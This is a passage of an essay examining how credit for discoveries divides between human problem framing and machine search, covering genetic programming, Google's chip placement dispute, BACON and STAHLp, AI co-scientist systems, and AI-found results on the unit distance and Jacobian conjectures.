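Koza and Poli note that steps 1 and 2 define the search space and step 3 specifies the goal. They call the remaining two steps administrative. During a run, people usually do nothing except perhaps decide when to end it.

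For electrical circuits, the basic functions place components such as transistors, capacitors and resistors. The evolved program is a set of instructions for building on a very simple circuit, which Koza calls the embryo. The embryo typically has a signal source, a load and a wire between them that the program may alter. One instruction might turn the wire into a capacitor, and another might split it in two so that later instructions can work on each part. A circuit simulator then computes how the finished circuit behaves, and the fitness measure compares that behavior with what the person wanted.

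People supply the starting circuit and the parts list, but can easily reuse them. Koza and Poli point out that the same set of functions works for amplifiers, filters and many other circuits, so the main new work for each circuit is the fitness measure. For ordinary programs, a version called the Genetic Programming Problem Solver removes steps 1 and 2 by always using basic arithmetic and a conditional operator.

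Koza and Poli count 36 cases in which genetic programming produced results competitive with human work. In a later count, from 2008, Koza lists 28 cases related to patents and more than a dozen others. The 28 include circuits and other designs that did the same job as a patented invention, designs that infringed an earlier patent, and new designs that might themselves deserve a patent, so not all of them are reinventions.

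Matching a patent is a hard test for a search, because patent offices reject designs that would be obvious to an expert. We learn less from it about framing, because a person who wants to reinvent a filter can specify exactly which frequencies should pass. The original inventor may also have had to recognize that such a filter was possible and worth having. The lists contain only successes, so they can't show how often people performed the five steps and got nothing useful.

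### A ratio that nobody measured

In a 2003 book, Koza and colleagues proposed comparing methods of automated design by their *A/I ratio*, the ratio of the artificial intelligence a method delivers to the human intelligence people put into it. A high ratio means that people get a lot back for a little effort. In the tutorial slides *Introduction to Genetic Programming*, Koza (2004) claims that genetic programming "now routinely delivers high-return human-competitive machine intelligence". The abstract of *Human-competitive machine invention by means of genetic programming* (Koza, 2008) calls the method an automated invention machine.

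The ratio of A to I seems never to have been measured. *Analyzing a Decade of Human-Competitive (“HUMIE”) Winners* (Kannappan, Spector and colleagues, 2014) discusses it at length without giving a value for any design, and it is hard to see how it could have, because neither A nor I has a unit.

One could measure A by computing time and I by human working time. According to the NASA release, the first ST5 antenna took about 10 hours on 120 personal computers, or 1,200 computer-hours, and the team estimated the human work at three person-months. That gives 400 computer-hours per person-month, but the figure would drop to about 12 if the four programmers' two years counted in full. Worse, a less efficient algorithm that needed ten times as much computing to find the same antenna would have a ratio ten times as high.

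Measuring A by the value of the result avoids this absurdity but would count the human contribution in both A and I, since a flight-ready antenna is valuable partly because people asked for the right antenna.

Kannappan and colleagues reject the ratio for a different reason. They examined the 42 winners from 2004 to 2013 of the Humies, annual awards for evolutionary algorithms whose results are competitive with human work. The ST5 antenna was among the first winners. Twenty of the winners solved design problems, counting game strategies as designs, and ten met the criterion about patents. Many combined evolution with a lot of expert knowledge. For instance, one system repaired faulty software by reusing code that people had written correctly elsewhere in the same program.

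Kannappan and colleagues therefore advise researchers to put in as much human knowledge as they can. They quote a proposal by co-author Moshe Sipper to ask whether the difference A − I is large enough to be meaningful. A chip that fits 1 or 2 percent more transistors could be very valuable, even if experts had supplied nearly everything in its design. Sipper adds that if human knowledge makes a problem trivial, the problem was probably not hard to begin with.

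The formula A − I has the same defect as the ratio, since subtraction also requires a common unit. But the idea behind it is sound, and it can be measured in the design's own units by comparing the best result experts reach alone with the result they reach using the search. This comparison measures the gain from search under a good framing, but not the gain from the framing itself.

The awards also don't show how much of the credit belongs to people, because none of their eight criteria measures human contribution. The criteria, which Koza and Poli reprint, all concern the quality or difficulty of the result. An entry can qualify, for example, by improving on a patent or by beating human players in a regulated competition. The survey also covers only winners, and two of its authors had won eight of the awards between them, so it is better evidence of what evolutionary algorithms can achieve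 than of how often they achieve it.

### Lenat's 60/40

One researcher, Douglas Lenat, gave a numerical estimate of how much he and his program each contributed. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, he developed Eurisko, a program that looked for new concepts and rules of thumb and could modify its own rules. Lenat used it to design fleets for a tournament of the space-battle game Traveller, in which players spend a fixed budget on warships under a long list of rules. The fleets won in 1981 and again in 1982, after the organizers had changed the rules.

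In *EURISKO: A Program That Learns New Heuristics and Domain Concepts* (1983), Lenat estimated, from his own impression of the work, that he deserved about 60 percent of the credit and Eurisko 40 percent. After every 12 hours or so of computing, he had gone through the program's output, removing rules that seemed wrong and rewarding those that looked promising. Because he intervened between stretches of search, this work was partly framing and partly selection of results.

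Lenat also thought that neither he nor Eurisko could have won alone, which matters more than the percentages. If so, the averaging rule from game theory gives each half the credit for winning, and the 60/40 estimate must refer to something else, such as effort or the number of good ideas. Nobody tested the claim that both were needed by entering a fleet Lenat had designed without the program.

### Google's chip layouts

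Outsiders did test such a claim in a dispute over chip design. Part of designing a chip is placing its macros, large ready-made blocks such as memories, among many more small components called standard cells. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (*Nature*, 2021), Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google trained a neural network to do this by trial and error. The network placed the macros one by one on a grid, and a conventional method then arranged the cells in clusters.

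The network optimized a proxy that combined estimates of wire length, wire crowding and component density. Engineers care about speed, power consumption and area, which take far longer to calculate. Google's researchers reported that the method produced layouts in under six hours that were at least as good as those of human experts, and Google used it for its own AI processors.

In 2023, Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, published *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*. They worked from code that Google had released and rebuilt the missing parts. Their first objection was that the code grouped cells using initial component positions from a commercial design tool. When they removed this information, the layouts got worse. Some of the credit therefore seemed to belong to the commercial tool, which had already placed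 the components once.

The other main objection concerned the baselines. Simulated annealing, a decades-old method based on random changes, beat Google's method on the proxy in most of the group's tests. A recent commercial tool generally produced better finished layouts. The proxy was only weakly related to the final measures of quality, so finding lower proxy scores would not necessarily have produced a better chip.

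Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the San Diego group had not trained the network on other chips beforehand, although learning from earlier chips was central to the method. They wrote that the group had also used much less computing power and stopped the training too early. They added that the initial positions served only to group the cells and that the method could do without them. *Nature* had attached a warning to the original paper in 2023 while it looked into the criticism. It removed the warning in 2024 and published an addendum with more details of the method.

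The reply weakens the comparison of search methods, because a learning method tested without its usual training does not fairly represent the original. It does less to settle how much credit the framing deserves. Training on earlier chips happens before the search on a new chip begins, so it is part of the framing for that chip, even though a machine did the learning. A fair test would run Google's method and simulated annealing with and without the initial positions, with full training and equal budgets, and compare the speed, power and area of all the finished layouts.

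The exchange of 2023 and 2024 did not produce a test that both sides accepted. Google's strongest evidence is that its layouts went into several generations of working processors. That shows the layouts were good enough to manufacture, but the designs are secret, so outsiders can't test how well another method would have done on them.

### The missing comparison for ST5

The missing comparison is easier to identify for the antenna, because the team's papers describe both the framing that failed and the one that worked. The table shows which combinations could meet the requirements for the second orbit. Random search is the weaker method.

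| | Random search | Evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|
| Four identical arms | impossible | impossible |
| One unbranched arm | not tested | successful |

The symmetry argument fills the top row without any experiment. How the credit divides depends on the empty cell, which is whether random search among single-armed antennas would also have found an acceptable design. If it would have, the averaging rule gives the change of framing all the credit. If not, framing and search get half each. Lohn and colleagues wrote that their goal was an antenna that met the requirements, so they did not compare their algorithms with each other or with any other search method.

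The papers also leave out some of the human work. The team made "numerous runs" for the first antenna and selected the best design, but the papers don't give the number of runs or the number of set-ups the team abandoned, and nobody can recover those numbers now. The empty cell could still be filled, because the published targets, weights and size limits would let another team approximate the original problem and run a random search on it.

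## What people supplied in computer-aided scientific discoveries

BACON is a series of programs that look for scientific laws in tables of numbers. Pat Langley, Herbert Simon, Gary Bradshaw and Jan Żytkow developed it from 1978 onwards, and it recovered several famous laws, including Kepler's third law of planetary motion. It is harder to say where the framing ends in science than in antenna design, because scientists often have to work out what to measure before there is anything to optimize.

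### Kepler's third law in three steps

Kepler's third law states that D³/P² is the same for every planet, where D is the planet's average distance from the sun and P is the time it takes to complete one orbit. The BACON program started from a table of D and P values and applied three rules. If a quantity was nearly constant, the program reported a law. If two quantities rose together, it divided one by the other. If one rose while the other fell, it multiplied them.

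The table applies these rules to real planets. The distances, in units of the earth's distance from the sun, are those Kepler used in 1618, which Heeffer reprints in *Models of Scientific Discovery*. The periods are modern values in years.

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.388 | 0.241 | 1.610 | 0.625 | 1.006 |
| Venus | 0.724 | 0.615 | 1.177 | 0.852 | 1.003 |
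| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.235 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 5.200 | 11.86 | 0.438 | 2.280 | 1.000 |
| Saturn | 9.510 | 29.46 | 0.323 | 3.070 | 0.991 |

D and P rise together, so the program computes D/P. D/P falls as D rises, so the program multiplies D/P by D and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies these two terms and gets D³/P², which is constant to within 1 percent.

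The first version of BACON had an easier task. Its table contained three invented planets with distances of 1, 4 and 9 and periods of 1, 8 and 27, which fit the law exactly. Heeffer points out that a quadratic formula fits them exactly too:

P = (11D² + 85D − 36)/60.

This formula fits even Jupiter and Saturn well, but it gives Mercury a period of minus eight days. BACON could not find it because its rules only multiply and divide. Heeffer concludes that the developers had set up the rules to find Kepler's law. That is a little harsh, since the same approach recovered other laws, but the developers had decided beforehand what form a law could take.

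A later version used realistic values and replaced the period with the angle a planet moves through each day. Heeffer objects that no such table appears in Kepler's book, but this objection matters less because the angle is 360 degrees divided by the period in days.

### Who chose the two columns

Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992), in *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, used BACON as a leading example of a wider fault in artificial intelligence. Kepler had many kinds of data, open to many interpretations. BACON's developers knew the answer and gave the program only the two quantities that mattered. Chalmers and colleagues argued that this skipped the part of the discovery that most needs explaining.

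A rough count shows how much the choice of columns could matter. There are 36 terms of the form DᵃPᵇ, where D is distance, P is period and each exponent is a nonzero whole number from −3 to 3. Two of them are constant (D³/P² and its inverse), so a blind guess succeeds one time in 18. If the table had ten columns, including such things as brightness and colour, and only distance and period were related by a law, there would be 45 possible pairs and a blind guess would succeed one time in 810. Picking the right pair would make a guess 45 times as likely to succeed, while BACON's rules could improve the remaining odds by a factor of 18 at most. With only three columns, the rules would contribute more than the choice of columns. Whether that choice was "most of the discovery" therefore depends on how many other columns Kepler could reasonably have considered, which nobody has counted.

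Kepler's history complicates the objection. According to Heeffer, Kepler had the necessary data for 17 years before he found the law in 1618, so having the right columns was not enough. He was looking for a different kind of pattern, in which God had arranged the planets by the proportions of regular solids and musical intervals. In 1599 he used musical ratios to calculate the planets' distances and got 4.745 for Jupiter, when observation gave 5.246. He never explained how he thought of comparing powers of distance and period. The idea came to him on 8 March 1618, but he miscalculated, and he did not get it to work until 15 May.

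The law of refraction, which describes how light bends when it enters water or glass, is a clearer case of hindsight. The ratio between the sines of the two angles is constant. In a note that Heeffer quotes, BACON's developers wrote that for one version of the program they "simply told the system to examine the sines". Kepler had to guess which lengths to compare in a diagram of light rays. He tried eleven ratios, all wrong, although the right one was in the same diagram. His data were also misleading. His source had copied nearly every figure from Ptolemy's refraction tables, which follow a smooth quadratic pattern, probably because someone had adjusted the measurements to fit a rule. Heeffer argues that a program fitting curves to those tables would have found the wrong law.

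Simon and Langley's side regarded fitting formulas as only one part of science. In their book, the BACON team guessed that finding laws in data might take up 1 to 10 percent of a scientist's time, but admitted they had no figures. If that is right, BACON automated a small share of the working hours, but the estimate doesn't show how much the remaining work contributes to a particular discovery. The team also regarded the rest as problem-solving that other programs could do. Langley (2024), in *Integrated Systems for Computational Scientific Discovery*, lists eight component abilities, including forming categories and inferring causes, and defines the task in each case as a search in which the data, the existing knowledge and a space of possible answers are given. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, similarly defends BACON as a computational account of one part of discovery.

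Chalmers and colleagues had anticipated this defence. They argued that no separate module could supply ready-made representations, because how people perceive a situation cannot be separated from how they think about it. Kepler's years of trying one kind of proportion after another suggest that scientists change their description of a problem while working on it, but don't show that a program couldn't do the same.

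### Five points of influence and seven discoveries

By the late 1990s, programs had helped to find results that were new to science. Langley (1998), in *The Computer-Aided Discovery of Scientific Knowledge*, reviewed seven of them and asked what people had done in each case. A journal version, *The computational support of scientific discovery*, followed in 2000. Langley identified five steps at which developers or users influence such a program:

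1. formulating the problem so that an existing method can solve it
2. choosing how to represent the data and the possible answers
3. collecting and preparing the data
4. adjusting and running the algorithm
5. filtering and interpreting the output

The first three are framing, the fourth is tuning the search, and the fifth is selecting from its results. The seven discoveries came from very different fields.

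| Subject | What the program produced | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Stars | classes based on infrared spectra | satellite data, and an astronomical meaning for the classes |
| Chemicals that cause cancer | rules for recognizing them | classified examples and constraints from toxicology |
| Chemicals that cause mutations | rules about molecular structure | a description of each molecule by its atoms and bonds |
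| Slags from metalworking | numerical relationships | choices about which data to plot and compare |
| Graph theory | conjectures | the properties to compare, and the proofs |
| Growth of algae | equations for change over time | the measured quantities and the permitted kinds of equation |
| Catalytic reactions | possible sequences of reaction steps | chemical constraints and laboratory tests |

The mutation study shows how much the second step can contribute. Its program examined 230 compounds and produced readable rules, such as that a compound is mutagenic if a certain kind of carbon atom is attached to a ring of six atoms. It could produce such a rule only because people had described the molecules atom by atom. The same search could not have expressed the rule using a table of weights and melting points.

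In graph theory, the program Graffiti generated the conjecture that the average distance between points in a network never exceeds a quantity called the independence number, which the mathematician Fan Chung then proved. Graffiti did more than optimize a score, since it produced a statement worth proving, but its author had chosen which properties of networks it could compare.

Langley recommended such interventions as the best way to use discovery software and wanted future programs to give people more opportunities to intervene. Earlier critics had treated the interventions as evidence that the programs were not really discovering anything. The review covers only successes, and we can't tell from it how much each step contributed, because nobody reran the searches with a worse representation or without the experts.

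Raúl Valdés-Pérez, a computer scientist whose group wrote the program for catalytic reactions, traced each of the group's discoveries to a new representation of the task. For reactions, chemists entered the starting materials, the products and whatever else they knew, and the program listed the simplest sequences of steps consistent with all of it. For one reaction it generated 41 hypotheses, which chemists tested in the laboratory. The systematic search was itself valuable, because a person is likely to stop at the first few plausible sequences. But the search was possible only after someone had found a way to describe reaction steps that let a computer list them all.

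Epstein, in *Knowledge Representation in Automated Scientific Discovery*, goes further and writes that the right representation makes discovery "nearly effortless". The 41 laboratory candidates are a reason to doubt this, since somebody still had to find out which of them was true. People also supply the constraints that make a model scientifically plausible. Bridewell and Langley (2010), in *Two Kinds of Knowledge in Scientific Discovery*, point out that these often remain implicit. A scientist who rejects an absurd equation at a glance may not realize that the program needs a rule to exclude it.

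### The easy problem and the hard problem

In *Artificial intelligence for science*, Battleday and Gershman (2024) turned the objection to BACON into a general claim about AI. The "easy problem" of science, as they call it, is to optimize something once people have specified the inputs, the outputs and a measure of success, though this may take years of engineering. The "hard problem" is to come up with that specification by deciding which phenomena a theory should explain and which constraints it must satisfy. Scientists go back and forth between the two because they often discover, while trying to solve a problem, that it was the wrong one.

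Their main historical case is the discovery of oxygen. In the 18th century, chemists believed that a heated metal gives off a substance called phlogiston and turns into a powder, its calx. In 1986, Rose and Langley published STAHLp, a program that revises chemical beliefs when they conflict. It started with two:

- mercury consists of calx of mercury and phlogiston
- calx of mercury consists of mercury and a colourless gas

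Substituting the first belief into the second makes calx of mercury consist of itself, phlogiston and the gas. STAHLp cancels the calx on both sides, leaving nothing on one side and phlogiston and the gas on the other, and treats this as an error. It lists four ways of balancing the equation, traces each back to the starting beliefs and chooses the change that affects the fewest other statements. That change adds the gas to the mercury in the first belief, so mercury takes in the gas, which is oxygen, when it turns into calx.

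Battleday and Gershman see hindsight in every part of this set-up. STAHLp accepts any name as a substance, but chemists in continental Europe did not think air could enter into chemical combination. Its input was two statements from a large and contradictory body of evidence, in which many metals other than lead did not clearly gain weight when heated. It also treats an equation with nothing on one side as an error, which assumes that matter never disappears. Many chemists at the time thought that some substances, including diamond, could dissipate into nothing.

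Antoine Lavoisier brought air into chemistry, compared the total weight, including gases, before and after a reaction, and used density to calculate the weights of gases from their volumes. When the results didn't agree, he concluded that there were several kinds of air with different densities and had new equipment built to measure them. This work was needed before the problem looked like the one STAHLp solved.

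The same pattern appears in AlphaFold2, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. It reduced the average error from 0.3 to 0.1 nanometres, which made the predictions precise enough for biologists to use. The original problem was to explain step by step how a chain of amino acids folds. AlphaFold2's developers replaced it with the easier problem of predicting only the final shape, because they had a huge number of protein sequences and a type of neural network that could learn from them. Battleday and Gershman attribute much of the success to this choice. The choice also limits AlphaFold2, which doesn't model the folding itself and is weaker on proteins that have few known relatives and on the effects of new mutations.

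### Could the programs have framed the problem?

In these cases, people framed the problems that the programs solved. Whether a machine could have framed them depends on the machine. STAHLp has a fixed set of operations, none of which could lead it to propose weighing the gases. AI Feynman, a program that finds physical formulas, receives a table in which people have already chosen the variables. One of its test tables for gravity lists two masses, their positions and Newton's gravitational constant, a quantity that Newton's theory had to introduce. The code of programs like these shows that they can't revise the problem.

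We can't tell what people supplied to a language model by reading its code, because its training material includes many accounts of how scientists came to ask their questions. Battleday and Gershman, who recognize this, discuss the AI Scientist, a 2024 system from Sakana AI that proposes ideas for machine-learning experiments, checks whether they are new, runs them and writes papers. They judge its ideas to be mostly recombinations of existing techniques, but leave open whether its successors will produce radical innovations. Their statement that the hard problem is beyond current algorithms therefore describes the systems of 2024, most of which had never been tried on it. SAGA, which added its own objectives while designing antibiotics, has since done some of what they call constraint specification.

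They also write that the overall objective of science is clear, namely to account for more data with our theories. If so, a machine might find good problems by searching over possible framings, but the framings would be hard to evaluate. Checking a packing of circles takes a fraction of a second, whereas it took many years of experiments to show the value of Lavoisier's decision to treat air as a chemical substance.

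In *How are Scientific Concepts Birthed?*, Aguilar and Aguirre (2025) try to formalize part of the hard problem. They express ways of forming concepts, such as drawing a distinction or changing a concept while preserving a property, as rules in type theory, a branch of logic. They then have a program reconstruct Einstein's path to the idea that time is relative. But they derived the rules from the history they were reconstructing, so the objection to BACON applies here too. Historical tests are even harder to run on a language model, because its training data already includes accounts of Lavoisier and Einstein.

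### A question about bacteria

A test on an unpublished result avoids that problem. In 2025, Google reported such a test of its AI co-scientist, a system in which several language-model agents generate, debate, rank and refine hypotheses. José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London were studying cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria. These elements build their own protein shells but take their tails from phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage's tail usually fits only certain bacteria, so it was puzzling that the same elements occurred in several species. After years of work, the team had found that the elements can use tails from different phages, but had not published this.

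The scientists gave the system a short document with the background, their question and references to earlier work. They asked how the same elements could have got into such different bacteria. Two days later, the system's top-ranked hypothesis was that the elements combine with tails from various phages. Penadés was impressed and said the system's other suggestions were also plausible, including one the laboratory had not considered.

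Critics pointed out that the material included a 2023 paper by the team, which had already shown that the elements take tails from phages. The remaining step was to suppose that the tails could come from phages that infect different species. Penadés agreed that all the pieces had been published separately and credited the system with putting them together.

The system therefore did useful work on a question that people had framed very well. They had noticed that the elements occurred in surprisingly many species, realized that this needed explaining and selected the relevant background. They also already knew the answer when they wrote the question, so their wording may have pointed towards it. A fairer test would use questions that scientists had written before starting their experiments. The system's two days and the team's several years are not directly comparable, because the team spent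 most of that time showing that the hypothesis was true.

### The dispute over choosing problems

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that larger models alone won't end this division of labour. They accept that AI systems are useful collaborators, and limit their argument to the natural sciences, where experiments are slow and their results need interpreting. They don't dispute claims of autonomy in mathematics, where software can check a proof within seconds.

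Bisht and colleagues use the search for solid materials that conduct lithium ions in batteries as their running example. An AI system can generate candidates with high conductivity, but a battery may still fail because the material reacts with the electrodes or is too expensive to manufacture. Somebody has to judge which of these obstacles matters most at the moment. Bisht and colleagues expect AI to make this judgement worse by drawing scientists towards whatever is easy to measure. They cite a study of 41.3 million papers in which scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics studied shrank by 4.6 percent. This correlation doesn't prove that AI caused the narrowing, since fields with plenty of data may attract both AI and many researchers.

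They also ran their own experiment, in which twelve leading language models from four providers read 50 papers on materials science and 52 on biology, and each proposed ten new hypotheses per paper. For the materials papers, hypotheses from different providers' models scored 0.64 for similarity, where 1 means the same meaning, while repeated answers from a single model scored 0.72. Asking ten models for one hypothesis each, instead of one model for ten, raised the effective number of distinct ideas only from 2.9 to 3.6 for materials science and from 2.6 to 3.1 for biology.

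So a scientist who consults several models gains little variety. Bisht and colleagues suspect that the training that makes models agreeable to users also pulls them towards the consensus. But the experiment didn't compare the models with scientists, and ten scientists who read the same paper might also think of similar follow-up studies.

Bisht and colleagues also cite evidence about what agents do after they have a hypothesis. In a separate evaluation of more than 25,000 agent runs, the agents ignored evidence in 68 percent of cases and revised a refuted belief in only 26 percent. This is a serious weakness if machines are to reframe problems as Lavoisier did, because his reframing began with measurements that didn't fit the existing theory. But newer models may do better, and Bisht and colleagues still think autonomous AI scientists are possible with different training and a lasting record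 of what the system believes.

It is also unclear how removing people affects the results. Bisht and colleagues cite a controlled study in which people and AI together produced the best scientific work, and quality fell under full automation. But SAGA did about as well without its scientists on two of its design tasks. The findings may differ because SAGA's scientists had already stated a clear goal.

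The oldest counterexample is Adam, a robot that King's group built to study gene functions in yeast. Adam formed competing hypotheses, chose experiments that would distinguish between them, ran them with laboratory equipment and revised the probability of each hypothesis. King calls it the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge through such cycles. Adam chose its own questions in the sense that it decided which gene to investigate next and how, but people had chosen yeast, the type of question and the logical model of what biologists already knew.

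In 2025, a new version of Sakana AI's AI Scientist wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a machine-learning conference. The system came up with the idea itself, but the workshop set the theme and Sakana's staff picked three manuscripts to submit. Reviewers accepted one of the three. Workshops are also easier to get into than main conferences or journals.

In both cases, the machine chose questions within a field that people had marked out, which is also how many doctoral students begin. King is far more optimistic than Bisht and colleagues and thinks progress towards automating Nobel-quality discoveries is ahead of schedule, but still considers people better at identifying questions that are "important rather than merely tractable". To test that directly, AI systems and scientists would each have to choose questions in the same field and have equal resources for answering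 them. Judges who didn't know who had chosen each question could then assess the answers, probably several years later.

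## Old open problems solved by AI

In 2026, AI systems solved several mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. These cases form a natural experiment, because the wording of each problem stayed the same while the solver changed. The wording can't explain why the answers came in 2026, so the credit for the new success belongs to the solver.

But the wording of a problem is only part of its framing. A famous conjecture has an exact test of success, yet it leaves open whether to look for a proof or a counterexample, and where to look.

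### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A 16-by-16 grid with unit spacing has 480 such pairs. Shrinking the grid so that neighbours are a fifth of a unit apart raises the number to 976, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths*. Points five steps apart along a row or column are then one unit apart, and so are points three steps apart in one direction and four in the other, because 3² + 4² = 5².

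Erdős proved that well-chosen grids have at least n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The exponent falls slowly towards 1 as n grows. He conjectured that no arrangement can keep it above 1 by a fixed amount, and later offered $500 for a proof or disproof.

An unreleased OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture in May 2026. OpenAI (2026) describes it as a general-purpose model that was neither trained specifically for mathematics nor aimed at this problem, and says the company ran it on a collection of Erdős's problems. Nine mathematicians who studied the result report in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) that the model produced the mathematics in one go, and that people then improved the exposition with the help of OpenAI's coding assistant.

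The proof treats the grid point (a, b) as the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Two points are a unit apart if their difference has length 1, as 3/5 + 4i/5 does. The prime 5 factors as (2 + i)(2 − i), and dividing the first factor by the second gives 3/5 + 4i/5. Other primes that factor this way, such as 13 and 17, give differences of length 1 in other directions. Erdős used more and more of these primes, but each one requires a finer grid with more points, so the number of pairs a unit apart grows only slightly faster than the number of points.

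The model's proof keeps the primes fixed and enlarges the number system instead. The points form a grid in a space with f complex coordinates. As f grows, the same few primes split into more factors, and the number of steps of length 1 grows exponentially. In the systems the proof uses, a number with length 1 in one coordinate has length 1 in all of them, so a unit step never carries a point far outside a bounded region. Keeping only one coordinate of each point in such a region gives a set of points in the plane. This set has at most Aᶠ points and at least Bᶠ/2 unit distances, for suitable constants A and B. Because B is larger than A, the exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount as f grows. A 1964 theorem by Golod and Shafarevich guarantees that suitable systems exist.

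None of these tools was new. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". But the model chose to look for a counterexample and found the right family of number systems to search. In the searches for antennas and circle packings, people had made such decisions before the search began.

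### Why people had missed it

Thomas Bloom, one of the nine, says that to make the discovery, a good mathematician would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove something that Erdős and most experts believed, expect other number systems to be worth exploring, and know enough number theory to finish the argument. Few people met all four conditions.

Even someone who tried other number systems could easily have given up. Will Sawin explains that the natural first step is to choose one larger system and let the grid grow inside it. Every such system gives the same growth rate as Erdős's grid, so one sees no sign that changing the system helps. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample in number systems of limited size. He had thought of letting their size grow, but such constructions are hard to think through and often fail.

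W. T. Gowers proposes measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. If the hints take k bits to write down and the expert then works for a time t, the difficulty is roughly 2ᵏ + t, because an expert without the hints could try all 2ᵏ possibilities. The first hint here would be to look for a counterexample. It takes one bit, but Gowers argues it should count for more because it is surprising. For an expert who gave the conjecture a 5 percent chance of being false, it would count as log₂(1/0.05), or about 4.3 bits. Two more hints would lead from the grid to other number systems and then to a sequence of growing ones. Gowers suspects the full list is fairly short.

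A later test supports this. According to Understanding AI, the mathematician Xiao Ma found that the publicly available GPT-5.5 could also disprove the conjecture if given a small hint. The stronger internal model needed no hint, though it succeeded only about half the time even with the largest budget. A hint therefore made up for a weaker solver. But Ma already knew the answer, and before May 2026 few people had any reason to suggest a counterexample.

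### What people did with the proof

Mathematicians soon simplified the argument and strengthened it. The model's proof gave no figure for how far above 1 the exponent stays. The simplified proof in Alon and colleagues' paper gives an excess of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, and Sawin raised it to 0.014 in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026). *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a version that assumes two older theorems and is written in 14,831 lines of Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs.

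Bloom, Sawin and others then used similar techniques to settle another Erdős question, the sum-product conjecture. Bloom had thought about that problem before. He told New Scientist, as quoted in Smithsonian Magazine, that people try harder once they know something might be possible. The model's answer thus helped people decide which problem to attack next and how.

### The Jacobian conjecture

The German mathematician Ott-Heinrich Keller posed the Jacobian conjecture in 1939 (Fortune, 2026). It concerns maps that take a list of numbers and return a list of the same length, using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches volume near a point. Near any point where it is not zero, the map is reversible, meaning that the output determines the input. Keller conjectured that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map is reversible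 as a whole.

In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample with three variables. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, note that the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the model Claude Fable with work leading to the map. With p = 1 + xy and q = 4 + 3xy, the map sends (x, y, z) to the three numbers

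p³z + y²pq,

y + 3xp²z + 3xy²q,

2x − 3x²y − x³z.

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so the output doesn't determine the input. Anyone can check the three points by hand in a few minutes. Ramos and colleagues verified the result independently with the proof checker Isabelle, and Lean versions appeared on the day of the announcement.

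Finding the map is much harder than checking it. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao notes that three polynomials of degree seven could give a determinant of degree 18. A polynomial of that degree has 1,329 coefficients besides the constant, and all of them must be zero. (Tao gives 1,299, apparently a slip.) The three polynomials have only 360 coefficients to adjust, so a blind search would almost certainly have failed.

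Mathematicians have since found a more natural way to describe the map, which Tao explains using the multiplication of low-degree polynomials. A linear polynomial times a quadratic one gives a cubic. A cubic with three different roots can come from three such pairs, because any of the roots can belong to the linear factor, so the product doesn't determine the pair. It does determine the pair among nearby ones, because a small change leaves the linear factor's root close to where it was and away from the other two. The two factors have five coefficients in total, and two well-chosen conditions leave a three-dimensional set of pairs. Three free coordinates describe this set completely, which is what a counterexample requires. Tao still has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for that last step, and the conjecture remains open for two variables.

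The reformulation in terms of factors would have made the search far easier, but it came after the answer. People had supplied the question and some encouragement. According to a footnote in Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), the prompt for the Jacobian conjecture contained messages similar to those in a later attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, such as "believe in yourself".

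### Old questions and stronger solvers

An Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician asked an unreleased model to take a "real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. The model's first 650 ideas all failed. After more encouragement, it coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half. It didn't prove the hypothesis, but it raised the share of these zeros proven to lie on the line from 41.6 to 67.2 percent. The encouraging messages contained no mathematics. According to Anthropic, they seem to have helped the model overcome its doubts about making progress, so the encouragement, a small part of the framing, affected how long the search went on.

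Anthropic described that attempt in August 2026. Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge used the company's models in November to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean. The November attempt used different models on the same problem statement.

In 2016, the computer scientist Henry Yuen proved that when two players share entangled quantum particles, their chance of winning many copies of a game at once falls as the number of copies grows. He could not prove that it falls exponentially. Yuen writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that he gave this problem to GPT-5.5, which made little progress. A month later, OpenAI sent him a proof from an internal model. The proof starts where his own paper stopped, so the search also had a good starting point.

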